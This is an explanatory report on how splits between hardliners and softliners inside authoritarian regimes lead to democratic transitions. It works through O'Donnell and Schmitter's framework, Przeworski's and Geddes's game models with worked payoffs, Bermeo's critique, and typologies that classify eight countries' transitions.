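# Elite Splits and Softliner-Hardliner Bargains in Transitions from Authoritarian Rule

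## What is a split in an authoritarian regime?

An authoritarian regime is a system of rule in which citizens cannot remove those in power through free and fair elections. The generals, ministers or party secretaries who run such a regime disagree about many things, including budgets and promotions. Political scientists call a disagreement among them, open or hidden, an elite split when it is about whether and how the regime itself should continue. Guillermo O'Donnell and Philippe Schmitter gave the idea its standard form in *Transitions from Authoritarian Rule* (1986), where they argued that dictatorships start to give way when their own leaders divide. They used "transition" for the interval between one political regime and the next, which may end in democracy, a new dictatorship or revolution.

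### The four actors

Hardliners are regime insiders who want to keep authoritarian rule and will use force to do so. Some care mainly about their posts and their share of the spoils, and O'Donnell and Schmitter thought these people could be bought out during a transition. The core hardliners regard democracy as a disease that they have a mission to eradicate, and they keep plotting coups after free elections.

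Softliners are insiders who think that the regime must open up or seek electoral consent. They need not be democrats, and in a regime's early years they are indistinguishable from hardliners because they are just as ready to use or excuse repression. They change when they conclude that the regime will soon need some kind of electoral legitimacy and cannot wait too long to restore certain freedoms. Between the world wars, rulers could plausibly present fascism or corporatism as a permanent answer to political disorder. After 1945 few could, so they practised dictatorship while promising democracy at some later date, and softliners start to plan for that date. Some are ready to retire, some want an opening that lets them keep their offices, and others expect to run for election and win.

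In the opposition, moderates will accept guarantees for the regime's members in exchange for democracy, and radicals reject them. O'Donnell called the radicals "maximalists" in his original 1979 scheme, which Mainwaring (1989) summarizes in *Transitions to Democracy and Democratic Consolidation*. He also included opportunists, former supporters of the regime who join the opposition late and without much commitment to democracy. Later writers built game models with the four main actors.

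### Liberalization and democratization

Liberalization occurs when a regime widens civil rights but does not let elections decide who governs. Censors relax, courts start to honour habeas corpus, and people can meet and complain without going to prison. Democratization is the move to a system in which free elections decide who governs.

In 1973, Georgios Papadopoulos tried to liberalize the military regime that had ruled Greece since a coup in 1967, and which he led. Middlebrook writes in *Notes on Transitions from Authoritarian Rule in Latin America and Latin Europe* that hardliners under Dimitrios Ioannides then took control and the attempt failed. Civilian rule returned only in 1974, after the regime's disastrous intervention in Cyprus.

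O'Donnell and Schmitter use two Spanish puns to name regimes between dictatorship and democracy. A *dictablanda* is a dictatorship that grants freedoms without answering to voters. The word replaces the *dura* (hard) in *dictadura* (dictatorship) with *blanda* (soft). A *democradura* holds elections but excludes some people or issues from them.

Rulers who liberalize usually hope to stop there, relieving pressure and gaining information and support while remaining unaccountable. Stopping is hard because each person who uses a new freedom and goes unpunished lowers the apparent risk for the next. A government that has granted some rights also struggles to justify withholding the others. O'Donnell and Schmitter treated this as a tendency that rulers can reverse, especially early on, when the new freedoms still depend on the rulers' goodwill.

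### The Wilson Center project

The idea came out of a project that O'Donnell and Schmitter started in 1979 at the Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars in Washington. O'Donnell was already known for his work on the opposite subject, the rise of authoritarian rule. According to Biekart (2015), in *Guillermo O'Donnell's 'Thoughtful Wishing' about Democracy and Regime Change*, he argued in a 1973 book that industrial modernization in Latin America tended to produce authoritarian rule, and coups in Chile, Uruguay and Argentina soon seemed to confirm this. He ran a research institute in Buenos Aires under threats from the military and the Montoneros, a Peronist guerrilla movement, before he left for Brazil in 1979.

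A first workshop met that September. Middlebrook's *Prospects for Democracy* reports that the participants listed factors that might trigger or shape a transition: how long the regime had lasted, how it came to power, who supported it, what institutions it kept, how harshly it repressed, and what role the army played. Alfred Stepan, a specialist on Latin American militaries, singled out the army's internal cohesion. Participants wrote working papers, and in October 1980 a larger conference examined thirteen countries, including failures such as Bolivia and Chile. The results appeared in 1986 as four volumes, the last of which was O'Donnell and Schmitter's short book of conclusions.

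Schmitter recalls in *Reflections on 'Transitology'* that he and O'Donnell found virtually no earlier literature and "ransacked" the other participants' case studies. In the book, they say they are not offering a theory. They thought people in a transition decide in a hurry, on bad information and without settled rules, so class structure and income predict outcomes much less well than in stable times.

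### The central claim

O'Donnell and Schmitter wrote that every transition begins as the direct or indirect result of "important divisions within the authoritarian regime itself", chiefly between hardliners and softliners.

Their main reason is that opponents alone cannot push out a regime that is united and both able and willing to repress. They can only endure such a regime or take up arms against it, and armed revolution rarely defeats a professional army. Nicaragua, where insurgents overthrew the Somoza dictatorship in 1979, was treated as an exception consistent with this argument, because its army was closer to a ruler's private guard and its business class was weak. Adam Przeworski, a Polish-born political scientist, made the same point more bluntly in a working paper for the project, *Some Problems in the Study of the Transition to Democracy*. He argued that most dictatorships had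 fallen only on the battlefield, and that the first critical threshold on any other route comes when a group inside the regime seeks support outside it.

The other reason is the evidence from the cases. In Brazil and Spain, senior regime figures chose to liberalize while the opposition was weak and disorganized. In Portugal, middle-ranking officers struck first. Greece, Peru and the Argentina of about 1970 had strong civilian oppositions, but even there softliners held enough posts to carry out an opening only after a series of putsches and purges.

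Part of the claim that transitions begin with a split in the regime follows from a definition. O'Donnell and Schmitter date a transition from the moment when rulers, "or, more often, some fraction thereof", announce wider rights and people believe them, so every transition they count starts from above. We still need evidence on whether a quarrel among the rulers led to the announcement, and what caused the quarrel.

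Mainwaring accepts that internal divisions are necessary, but he raises a serious difficulty on that second matter. Softliners may appear because the opposition is already strong, in which case the opposition has partly caused the split. The first quarrel within the regime also need not be about democracy. Nationalists may fall out with free-market economists, for example, and a faction that favours opening may form only after opponents exploit the disarray. Mainwaring thinks this is roughly what happened in Argentina between 1969 and 1973. The phrase "direct or indirect" is broad enough to cover such a case, but then the claim no longer shows who moved first, a question later researchers have tried to settle with statistics.

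### Why regimes divide

Succession is the most sensitive problem authoritarian rulers must manage among themselves, because they have no accepted way of choosing the next leader. Brazil's generals rotated the presidency and fought over it. In Spain, the timing of the opening depended on Francisco Franco's death in 1975. Personal dictators are a special obstacle because they cannot imagine the country without themselves. O'Donnell and Schmitter found no case in which such a dictator had begun or guided a transition; he either died or was overthrown by his colleagues.

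Economic failure divides rulers because they argue over who is to blame. In Peru, Greece and Argentina, most insiders came to see the regime as a failure by its own standards, and mediators stopped holding the coalition together. Success can divide rulers too. After a decade of growth, part of Brazil's business class turned toward limited democratization in the early 1970s because it worried about the expanding power of state agencies. Schmitter argued in *Speculations about the Prospective Demise of Authoritarian Regimes and Its Possible Consequences* (1979) that people like these, who profit from a regime without running it, have the means to desert it and may do so if they feel sure of keeping what they have. Because both good and bad performance can divide rulers, economic results do little to predict when a split will come.

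O'Donnell and Schmitter noted that military defeat had been the most frequent setting for transitions in recent decades, but they doubted that it was often the root cause. In their reading, Argentina's generals went to war over the Falklands, and the Greek colonels made a risky intervention in Cyprus, because their regimes were already at an impasse. Defeat then brought down regimes that internal decay had weakened.

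Governing also exposes officers to corruption and, worse in their eyes, turns promotions and commands into political rewards. They come to fear the damage to the army, and senior officers may eventually decide that it can keep its influence only by giving up direct responsibility for government.

The security services make this fear acute. Units that specialize in surveillance and torture gain resources and independence and start to win disputes with the regular forces. In time they use their methods on members of the regime, or on their friends and families, and use what they learn to affect careers. Even a professional officer who cares nothing for civil liberties may then want a civilian government to restrain these units.

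None of these pressures divides a regime automatically, since an insider who breaks ranks alone is likely to be ruined. Przeworski's working paper treats the problem as one of numbers. Suppose that an opening succeeds if at least *k* members of the ruling group back it. Each member then faces four possible outcomes:

| | Fewer than *k* − 1 others move | At least *k* − 1 others move |
|---|---|---|
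| **He moves** | He suffers for a failed revolt | He shares in the victory |
| **He stays put** | He keeps his place in power | He is left on the losing side |

If exactly *k* − 1 others move, an insider's own choice decides the outcome. With ten generals and a *k* of six, a general who wants an opening will stay loyal if he expects only two colleagues to move with him, while one who dislikes it may move if he expects eight others to. Behaviour can therefore change overnight even when interests do not. On this view, a leader's illness, a looming economic crisis, mass unrest or foreign pressure matters mostly because it leads each insider to think that others are now likely to move.

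### Looking outside, and the problem of timing

A softliner who lacks enough support inside the regime can look for allies outside it. Mainwaring, drawing on Stepan, describes military leaders who allied themselves with civilian politicians to offset the threat of a hardline coup. But the civilians gain influence through the alliance and will ask for more than the softliner meant to give.

Early in an opening, softliners bargain from strength because they can tell the opposition to accept modest reforms or see the hardliners return. O'Donnell and Schmitter called the game that follows "coup poker". In their account, the threat gradually becomes a bluff, because hardliners who seized power would have to remove the softliners as well as jail the opposition. Softliners and the opposition then share an interest in preventing a coup, which produces a tacit understanding between softliners and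 those opponents who care most about democracy. This understanding can lead to later pacts. Temperament also helps the two groups cooperate. Przeworski's paper describes softliners and moderates as averse to risk, and hardliners and maximalists as indifferent to it.

The best time for softliners to open a regime is when it is prosperous and popular, because they can then hope to set the terms and perhaps win the elections. But that is also when their case is weakest, because colleagues will ask why they should risk changing a successful regime. So rulers tend to miss this chance and liberalize in a crisis, when the opposition can see that they are in trouble. Rulers who liberalize from a position of strength, as in Brazil and Spain, keep more control over the pace and scope of change, and their supporters have better prospects under the new system.

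### Crowds

O'Donnell and Schmitter thought that elites and popular mobilization both shaped transitions. They expected what they called the "resurrection of civil society" to begin once softliners had prevailed and some protest was safe. A few individuals, often artists and intellectuals, test the limits first. Business people who once backed the regime begin to grumble in public, and lawyers and economists criticize it with professional authority. Human rights groups, which had spoken out when it was most dangerous, suddenly have a large audience. The greatest challenge comes from workers, whose unions the regime had suppressed or controlled and who have years of grievances over pay and rights. In the book's account, this mobilization follows the split and turns many limited openings into something that the people who began them never intended.

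The two authors feared that protest would go too far. If protesters threatened the army's chain of command, the country's territorial unity or private property, or if violence spread, even softliners would prefer repression. Yet the two authors wrote that when a coup seems near, the opposition should widen its activity, against the softliners' wishes, because hardliners would then have to repress far more people with an army that is already divided. They admitted that only good political judgment could show the opposition how far to go.

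Of the transitions O'Donnell and Schmitter studied, only those in Bolivia and Turkey ended in a successful coup. The count would be higher if it included the Greek opening of 1973, which it evidently leaves out. They also conceded that fear of a coup may have prevented coups by making everyone careful, which is hard to check.

### What the project was for

The project's members openly wanted dictatorships to end. Abraham Lowenthal, who directed the Wilson Center's Latin American Program, called their attitude "thoughtful wishing". Przeworski later explained how this attitude shaped the theory in the Social Science Research Council's *Democratization Revisited*. He describes a meeting where some forty scholars discussed democratization without once mentioning Barrington Moore or Seymour Martin Lipset, then the leading names on the subject. Moore traced democracy to agrarian class relations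 centuries earlier, and Lipset traced it to economic development. Neither theory left much for opponents of a current dictator to do. The participants preferred the *ruptura pactada*, a negotiated break with the old regime, because they thought nothing else was feasible.

Critics said Przeworski and his colleagues neglected long-term causes and were too willing to compromise, which some called betrayal. Przeworski rejects the charge of betrayal. Most participants were socialists of some kind, he says, and found it painful to concede social and economic goals, but "we were concerned first and foremost about stopping the killing." He takes the criticism about long-term causes more seriously, although long-run explanations had done no better in his own tests, where all the economic and cultural variables he could gather predicted only two of the 49 collapses of dictatorships between 1950 and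 1990. He grants that he and his colleagues had been chasing the latest events, and had thought so little about democracy itself that the disenchantment that followed it surprised them.

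## When does a split lead to democracy rather than repression?

Insiders who disagree over the future of their regime may settle their differences, or they may open the regime a little and then send in troops. Political scientists use game models to work out when insiders will instead let a transition run its course. The modeler lists the players, their choices and how each player ranks the possible results, then works out what each will do if they expect the others to pursue their own interests too. Adam Przeworski wrote the models on which much later work builds, first for the Wilson Center project and then in his 1991 book *Democracy and the Market*.

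### Breaking ranks

In Przeworski's tipping argument, an insider's best choice depends on how many colleagues he expects to break ranks. Some illustrative numbers, not Przeworski's own, show how sure he must be that they will.

Suppose a general values sharing in a successful revolt at 2 and keeping his present place in power at 1. If he stays loyal and the regime opens anyway, he is on the losing side, which he values at −1. If he joins a revolt that fails, he gets −4. Let *p* be his estimate of the chance that enough others will break ranks for the revolt to succeed. Breaking ranks then has an expected value of 2*p* − 4(1 − *p*), and staying loyal has an expected value of (1 − *p*) − *p*, so breaking ranks is the better choice when *p* is above 5/8, or about 63%.

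A second general, who dislikes the opening, would get 0 from its victory instead of 2. The same calculation gives him a threshold of 5/6, or about 83%. Both generals stay loyal if they put *p* at 0.5, and both defect if they put it at 0.9, even though one of them dislikes the opening.

There are two stable situations, one where everyone is loyal and one where everyone defects, because in each, nobody gains by acting differently alone. Game theorists call these equilibria. A leader's illness or a looming crisis can shift a regime from one equilibrium to the other, and Przeworski thought even a rumour that someone is about to change sides could do the same.

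The argument explains why regimes can split suddenly, but not what happens next. Insiders who have broken ranks may want only a new leader.

### Opening the regime

Przeworski's liberalization game of 1991 starts when softliners, whom he calls liberalizers at this stage, are strong enough to choose the regime's course. There are up to three moves:

1. The liberalizers keep the dictatorship as it is, or they open it and tolerate some independent organization.
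2. If they open it, society (the unions, churches, associations and opposition groups outside the regime) either enters the widened institutions on the regime's terms or goes on organizing on its own.
3. If society organizes on its own, the liberalizers either repress it or let the transition go on.

Repression can succeed or fail, so the game has five possible endings. The values in this table are again illustrative, and only their order matters for most of what follows.

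| Ending | How it comes about | Value to the liberalizer |
|---|---|---|
| Broadened dictatorship (*B*) | He opens, and society enters on his terms | 5 |
| Status quo (*S*) | He does not open | 4 |
| Harsher dictatorship (*N*) | He opens, society organizes, and repression succeeds | 3 |
| Transition (*T*) | He opens, society organizes, and he lets it go on | 2 |
| Insurrection (*I*) | He opens, society organizes, and repression fails | 0 |

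This liberalizer likes a broadened dictatorship best because he keeps power and gains allies against the hardliners. A harsher dictatorship is worse for him than the status quo because the hardliners who carried out the repression would dominate. He likes a transition still less because voters may remove him, and in an insurrection he may lose everything.

The way to solve a game like this is to start with the last move. Let *r* be the liberalizer's belief about the chance that repression will succeed. If he represses, he can expect *rN* + (1 − *r*)*I*. If he does not, he gets *T*. He therefore represses only if

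*rN* + (1 − *r*)*I* > *T*, which is the same as *r* > (*T* − *I*)/(*N* − *I*).

With *N* = 3, *T* = 2 and *I* = 0, the threshold is 2/3. A ruler who believes repression has a 0.8 chance of success expects 2.4 from it and represses, since a transition gives him only 2. If large protests lower his estimate to 0.5 without changing his preferences, he expects only 1.5 from repression and lets the transition go on. If he preferred a transition to a harsher dictatorship, the threshold would be above 1 and he would never repress.

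Society moves before the ruler does, and its choice depends on his estimate of the probability that a crackdown would work. If society knows that his estimate is 0.8, and would rather live in a broadened dictatorship than face a crackdown that will probably work, it joins the dictatorship on his terms. If it knows that his estimate is 0.5, it organizes, because he will give way.

A ruler who foresees all this will open at the start of the game if his estimate is 0.8, because he gets a broadened dictatorship, worth 5, instead of the status quo, worth 4. If his estimate is 0.5, he will not open, because the result would be a transition, worth 2. Neither ruler starts a transition, and this does not depend on the particular numbers. A transition requires the ruler to open, and a ruler who prefers the status quo to a transition will not open if he foresees one.

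If a transition occurs, at least one of the assumptions must be wrong. One possibility is that the liberalizer is secretly a democrat who prefers a transition to the status quo. If he values a transition at 4.5, he opens the regime and does not repress society when it organizes. He has to hide his preference from the hardliners, who would otherwise stop him, so he tells them that the opening will only broaden the dictatorship. Society may believe this too and settle for less than he would have given.

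The other possibility is that someone makes a mistake. A ruler may open the regime believing that repression would have a 0.8 chance of success and expecting society to enter quietly. Then far more people protest than he thought possible, his estimate falls to 0.5, and he lets a transition go on that he would never have started knowingly. Mikhail Gorbachev's concessions after 1985, which he meant to strengthen Soviet rule, look like a mistake of this kind. Society can also be wrong. If it thinks the ruler's estimate is 0.5 when it is really 0.8, it organizes and he represses. If his estimate is right, the result is a harsher dictatorship four times out of five. The same opening can therefore end in democracy or a crackdown, depending on what a few people believe about the police and the army.

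This explanation is hard to test because researchers rarely observe *r*. They can always say afterwards that a ruler who gave way must have expected repression to fail, but then the threshold only redescribes what happened. Testing the model requires evidence of what rulers believed before they decided, such as meeting minutes or the recollections of several participants.

### Why rulers misjudge their strength

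Repression may be one reason rulers get *r* wrong. The economist Ronald Wintrobe argued in 1998 that repression makes an autocrat less secure because it deprives him of information about discontent. *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) examines how real this problem is and how an autocrat might escape it.

But even a ruler with excellent information about people's attitudes could be badly wrong about protest. Hermansson (1992), in *Democratization of Eastern Europe*, uses a model by the sociologist Mark Granovetter in which each person joins a protest once a certain share of others have joined. In a hypothetical city, for example, 5% of people protest whatever happens, 15% will join once 6% are out, 50% will join once 20% are out, and the rest never will. Protest stays at 5%. If 1% of the city's people, all from the group waiting for 6%, lose their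 fear and go out regardless, protest reaches 6%. That brings out the remaining 14% of the group, and the resulting 20% bring out another 50%. Protest rises from 5% to 70% because 1% of the people changed their minds. Hermansson thinks that the growing demonstrations in Leipzig and on Wenceslas Square in Prague in 1989 followed this pattern, which would explain why they surprised the protesters as well as the rulers.

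An opening that ends badly for a ruler may still have been a reasonable gamble. In *The Authoritarian Wager*, Slantchev and Matush (2019) ask why rulers whose security forces could prevent protests sometimes permit them. In their model, a ruler who can repress all political action builds a despotic regime, while a ruler with more moderate capacity may prefer to allow open contestation, even though it can lead to conflict.

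### Reformers and moderates

Liberalizers who do not repress become what Przeworski calls reformers, and they have to decide how to leave authoritarian rule. In his extrication game, reformers and moderates choose allies at the same time. Reformers can stay with the hardliners or join the moderates, and moderates can join the radicals or deal with the reformers. Each cell of the table gives the reformers' ranking of the result, then the moderates', from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

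| | Moderates ally with radicals | Moderates ally with reformers |
|---|---|---|
| **Reformers ally with hardliners** | The old regime survives unchanged: 2, 1 | The regime survives and makes concessions: 4, 2 |
| **Reformers ally with moderates** | Democracy without guarantees: 1, 4 | Democracy with guarantees: 3, 3 |

Reformers rank democracy without guarantees last, because they lose office and have no protection against those who replace them. They would rather the regime survive unchanged, since they at least remain insiders. They like democracy with guarantees better still, because they are safe and the conflict is over. Their first choice is for the regime to survive with concessions, because they then govern and have gained ground on the hardliners. Moderates want democracy with as few conditions as possible, and they would rather get concessions than fight and lose.

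The reformers do better by staying with the hardliners, whatever the moderates do. If the moderates join the radicals, the reformers get a payoff of 2 by staying and 1 by leaving. If the moderates offer a deal, the reformers get 4 by staying and 3 by leaving. The moderates can see this, so they accept concessions (a payoff of 2) rather than fight alongside the radicals (a payoff of 1), and the regime survives.

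In this game the guarantees protect reformers but do not give them power. If the reformers think they can win elections, or at least enough votes to matter, they could also have power in a democracy, and may prefer democracy with guarantees (now 4) to a regime that makes concessions (now 3).

Even this is not enough. Once the reformers have left the hardliners, the moderates can get a payoff of 4 by joining the radicals and dropping the guarantees. Reformers who expect this go back to the hardliners. The moderates then settle for concessions, and the reformers are tempted to leave again, so no combination of choices is stable.

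According to Wikisum, an archive of graduate students' notes on political science, Przeworski argues that reformers and moderates could sustain a limited democracy if they played the game many times. But a country does not go through the same transition many times, so a deal requires the payoffs to change. Radicals might accept a limited democracy for now and pursue their aims within it. Or moderates might come to fear radicals more than they fear reformers, and so want the guarantees themselves. If moderates value democracy with guarantees at 4 and democracy without them at 3, the two sides reach a deal and neither gains by leaving it.

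Przeworski used "guarantees" mainly to mean rules. Nobody can promise how people will vote, but the two sides can agree on institutions that make some results less likely. Between 1902 and 1907, Swedish conservatives accepted a wider suffrage in return for proportional representation, which they expected to deny the Liberals and Social Democrats a majority. Przeworski recognized that a later majority may undo such an arrangement and that the army knows this.

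The table shows only the reformers and the moderates, but the outcome also depends on the hardliners and the radicals. The deal in the bottom right-hand cell is unlikely to hold unless the reformers can win over the hardliners or make them harmless, and the moderates can restrain the radicals.

### Officers and party cadres

Przeworski's reformers could be generals or party secretaries. Geddes (1999), in *What Do We Know About Democratization After Twenty Years?*, argues that the difference matters because most professional officers value the survival and unity of the army above everything else, including power, while party cadres, like politicians in a democracy, want office.

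Geddes models the officers' problem as a game between a majority faction that prefers to be in the barracks and a minority that prefers to govern. Each cell lists the majority's payoff first.

| | Minority for military rule | Minority for the barracks |
|---|---|---|
| **Majority for military rule** | 4, 5 | 0, −10 |
| **Majority for the barracks** | 3, −20 | 5, 4 |

Each faction loses only one point if the whole army does what the other faction prefers. The heavy losses come from acting separately. A minority that tries to seize power alone and fails gets −20, since its members face dismissal, court martial or execution. The majority also loses, because the army is weaker and the government will interfere in it more. If the majority takes power against the minority's will, the minority gets −10 for similar reasons, and the majority gets 0, because a divided army will struggle to hold on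 to power. So the factions want to act together. When quarrels over government start to split the army, most officers choose to return to the barracks, and the others follow rather than fight. Officers usually keep their careers, and nervous new governments often raise military budgets.

Officers' expectations about what their colleagues will do matter here, as expectations do in Przeworski's tipping argument. When a group of Spanish officers tried to seize power in 1981, the king telephoned senior commanders to say he would resist. Geddes thinks some officers obeyed the king out of loyalty, while others took his call as a sign of which side most of the army would be on.

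For party cadres, she gives these payoffs, with the rival faction's first:

| | Leader's faction in office | Leader's faction out of office |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival faction in office** | 8, 10 | 5, 1 |
| **Rival faction out of office** | 3, 9 | 0, 0 |

Both factions do best when they govern together. If the leader's faction shuts its rivals out, the rivals still get a payoff of 3, because the party follows many of their policies and their connections remain useful. If the party falls and the rivals hold seats in opposition, they get 5, which is less than they get inside a united ruling party. Geddes calls this a Stag Hunt, after a hunt that fails if anyone leaves. Her payoffs do not quite fit that game, because in a true Stag Hunt a hunter who expects the others to leave should leave too, while here each faction does better in office whatever the other does. If anything, this strengthens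 her conclusion that the factions have reason to stay together. Party factions quarrel, but ordinary cadres avoid taking sides until they see who wins. The ruling cliques around personal dictators behave similarly, except that a faction that loses favour can expect poverty, exile or worse.

Geddes tested the idea on 163 authoritarian regimes that existed at some time after 1945. Military regimes lasted about 9 years on average, personal dictatorships 15 and single-party regimes almost 23. Officers also gave up power under less economic pressure. Income per head grew by an average of 0.4% in the year before a military regime fell, but shrank by about 4% in the year before a single-party regime fell. Of the transitions from military rule, 31% led to stable democracies, compared with 16% of those from personal rule. Part of this gap arises because countries with military regimes tend to be richer,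 but some of it remained after she allowed for income.

These figures are consistent with her payoffs but do not show that the payoffs are the cause, since other features of armies could also make their governments brief. They may also explain why O'Donnell and Schmitter, who drew heavily on Latin American military regimes, gave splits such importance. Geddes notes that most transitions in Africa and after the Soviet collapse did not start with a split in the regime. Ruling parties there also had factions, but these had little reason to give up power until an outside shock came.

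### Protest as news for insiders

In the liberalization game, protest changes the ruler's estimate of whether repression will work. It can also change what his colleagues believe about one another. *Popular Protest and Elite Coordination in a Coup d'etat* (Casper and Tyson 2014) starts from the fact that citizens considering protest and insiders considering a coup both need enough others to act with them against the same leadership. Each citizen knows a little about how weak that leadership is, and a large protest makes their combined knowledge visible to everyone.

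This is more useful to a general than private information of the same quality. Suppose he reads a secret police report that the ruler is losing support. He lowers his estimate of the ruler's chances, but he does not know whether the other generals have seen the report. If he instead watches a huge crowd in the capital, he knows that they have seen it too, and that they know he has. In the terms used above, his estimate of *p* jumps. Casper and Tyson find that insiders "overreact" to protest, responding more strongly than the information about the ruler alone would justify, because its publicity helps them coordinate.

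The kind of protest may matter as well as its size. In *Squeaky Wheels and Troop Loyalty*, Johnson and Thyne studied protests and coups between 1951 and 2005 and expected protests that were nonviolent or near the capital to have the strongest effects.

However, insiders who coordinate do not necessarily want democracy. Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz distinguish coups by top leaders, which reshuffle the ruling coalition and rarely open the way to democracy, from coups from below, which can bring the regime down and create a democratic opening when successful. Protest can also unite officers against such an opening. Where an army has been fighting insurgents, soldiers often see peaceful demonstrators as another arm of the enemy and seize power to stop them. Casper and Tyson explain when insiders will act together, but we need the payoffs in the other models to predict what they will do.

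### Do radicals ruin transitions?

Przeworski's extrication game seems to imply that the opposition should keep the radicals quiet. O'Donnell and Schmitter similarly worried that softliners would return to repression if protest threatened the army or private property.

Nancy Bermeo objected to this in her 1997 article "Myths of Moderation". She pointed out that strikes, land seizures and political killings had accompanied successful transitions, with Portugal and Spain among her main examples. In her account, the elites who could have stopped these transitions let them continue because they expected the extremists to lose the elections. Geddes cites her among those who found that protest may push democratization further and faster than rulers intended, but adds that protest did not start the process in most Latin American cases.

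This is a serious objection to the advice, but the threshold for repression can accommodate it. Radical mobilization can change any of the terms in (*T* − *I*)/(*N* − *I*), as well as the ruler's estimate *r*, and these changes do not all point the same way. Take the earlier values, where the threshold was 2/3, and a ruler who puts *r* at 0.8 and would therefore repress:

- If radical groups would make an insurrection far bloodier, so that *I* falls from 0 to −3, the threshold rises to 5/6 and he does not repress.
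- If he becomes confident that voters will reject the radicals, so that *T* rises from 2 to 2.5, the threshold also rises to 5/6 and he does not repress.
- If he expects the radicals to win the elections and take his property, so that *T* falls from 2 to 1, the threshold falls to 1/3. He would now repress even if he put *r* at 0.5.

On this reading, strikes and occupations frighten rulers into repression mainly when rulers see them as a sign of who will govern. This is very close to Bermeo's own explanation, but it means giving up the simpler claim that moderates must control radicals before a deal is possible. Radicals who are noisy but unlikely to win may even help, since moderates who fear them have a reason to want the guarantees.

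Bermeo's evidence is also limited because it comes from transitions that succeeded despite radical mobilization. These cases show that such mobilization need not prevent democracy, but not how often it does. Finding that out would require including the openings that ended in repression, and asking whether rulers there feared the radicals would win or simply had an army willing to shoot.

### When the game changes during play

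Another criticism of these models is that the players change during a transition, whereas an ordinary game model fixes the players, their choices and their preferences before anyone moves. A liberalizer may become a reformer within months, and a crowd that did not exist in September may be the most important actor in November.

Hermansson models Przeworski's ideas as games between a regime and an opposition, each of which can compromise or confront the other. In his liberalization game, the regime would most like both sides to compromise, but would rather fight than give way to an opposition that confronts it. The opposition would most like to confront a regime that gives way, but would rather submit than fight. No outcome is stable. If both compromise, the opposition gains by confronting, and then the regime gains by fighting back. The opposition then does better to submit, which tempts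 the regime to open again. Hermansson thinks this explains why communist reforms before Gorbachev ended in renewed repression. If repression becomes so damaging to the regime that open conflict is its worst outcome, the regime gives way and the opposition wins.

He acknowledges a weakness in this account. To explain 1989, he has to assume that both sides suddenly changed their view of who would win an open conflict, which amounts to replacing one game with another. The changes in East Germany and Czechoslovakia were so rapid that he doubts they can be modeled as a single game. He suggests dividing the two players into hawks, doves and centrists inside the regime and individual citizens with their own thresholds outside it.

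A similar complaint came up in a university seminar on Przeworski's book. Brinson (2005), in *Weekly Reading Interrogations #3*, found another of its models, about economic reform, too simple to be plausible. The sociologist Erik Olin Wright replied in the margin that every model has to leave things out and should be judged by whether it directs researchers to something they would otherwise miss.

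The models of liberalization do fairly well by that standard when beliefs change, because they imply that researchers should look for evidence of what rulers thought about their own forces in the days before they decided. They do less well when preferences change. A ruler who stops repressing may have lowered his estimate *r*, or he may have met the opposition's leaders, found them reasonable and raised the value *T* that he puts on a transition. His behaviour would differ between the two cases only if repression became feasible again, for example because protest died down or loyal troops arrived. He would then go back to repression if his estimate had fallen, but not if he had come to prefer a transition.

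## What kinds of transition are there, and does the kind matter later?

Przeworski's extrication game can end in democracy with or without guarantees for the old rulers. Real transitions differ in more ways, and in the mid-1980s political scientists began sorting them into kinds. Many suspected that the way a country leaves authoritarian rule shapes the democracy it gets. Terry Lynn Karl, a political scientist who works on Latin America, asked in the National Research Council's *Getting to Democracy* (1991), "will these new experiments last?"

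### Four ways to sort transitions

In a 1986 comparison of Brazil and Spain, Donald Share and Scott Mainwaring sorted transitions by how much control the outgoing rulers keep. In a transition through transaction, the regime starts the opening and remains decisive throughout. In extrication, the rulers are weaker but can still bargain over the terms of their exit. In a collapse, they have almost no say.

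*How Countries Democratize* (Huntington 1991) classifies transitions by who leads them. In a transformation, those in power lead the change. In a replacement, the opposition leads, and the regime collapses or falls to its opponents. In a transplacement, the two sides act jointly. Huntington thought these were Share and Mainwaring's kinds under different names. The match is only rough, because a regime can dictate the terms of a change it did not want.

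Huntington counted 35 transitions between 1974 and 1990: 16 transformations, 11 transplacements, 6 replacements and 2 foreign interventions (Grenada and Panama). Six of these countries, including Taiwan and the Soviet Union, had liberalized but not yet democratized, and two, Nigeria and Sudan, had already returned to authoritarian rule. The total is therefore closer to a count of political openings than of new democracies.

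Huntington argues that each kind of transition requires a different balance of strength. A transformation happens only if softliners are stronger than hardliners, the government is stronger than the opposition, and moderates are stronger than radicals. In a replacement, the opposition must become stronger than the government, and moderates must again be stronger than radicals. In a transplacement, softliners and moderates must be roughly equal in strength, and each must be able to dominate the hardliners or radicals on their own side. These last conditions are close to those Przeworski sets for a deal between softliners and moderates to hold.

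Karl and Philippe Schmitter's scheme of 1991 combines two distinctions, whether elites or masses dominate the process and whether they proceed by compromise or force:

| | Elites dominate | Masses dominate |
|---|---|---|
| **Compromise** | Pact | Reform |
| **Force** | Imposition | Revolution |

A pact here is an agreement among a limited set of leaders that protects each side's vital interests during the transition. According to Welsh (1994), Karl and Schmitter found that the most successful transitions came by pact or imposition, with the old rulers still at least partly in control. They warned that Eastern Europe might turn out differently, and that their four kinds of transition were ideal types, which real countries only approximate.

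Munck and Leff (1997), in *Modes of Transition and Democratization*, objected that dividing actors into elites and masses puts regime insiders in the same group as the opposition leaders who challenge them. They instead classified transitions by whether insiders, challengers or both pushed for change, and by whether those who pushed confronted the old order or accommodated it.

### Eight countries, several labels

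The table classifies this report's eight countries by kind of transition. Munck and Leff covered only South America and Eastern Europe, so the table has no entries from them for countries elsewhere. Linz and Stepan (1996), in *The Implications of Prior Regime Type for Transition Paths and Consolidation Tasks*, and McFaul (2002), in *The Fourth Wave of Democracy and Dictatorship*, classified some of the same countries using their own categories.

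| Country | Huntington | Munck and Leff | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | Transformation | – | Transaction (Share and Mainwaring); pacted reform, then pacted rupture (Linz and Stepan) |
| Portugal | Replacement | – | – |
| Brazil | Transformation | Reform through transaction | Transaction (Share and Mainwaring) |
| Chile | Transformation | Reform from below | – |
| South Korea | Transplacement | – | – |
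| Taiwan | Transformation, incomplete in 1990 | – | – |
| Poland | Transplacement | Reform through transaction | Imposition from below (McFaul) |
| Hungary | Transformation | Reform through extrication | Imposition from below (McFaul) |

Huntington agrees with Munck and Leff on the facts of Chile's transition but classifies it differently, because he gives more weight to the rulers' control of the procedure than to their opposition to the result. He lists it as a change led from above because Augusto Pinochet's government wrote the timetable and followed it, though he adds that Pinochet expected to win the vote and left grudgingly. Munck and Leff argue that the push came from outside a regime that resisted it, and that the opposition won by working within the regime's rules.

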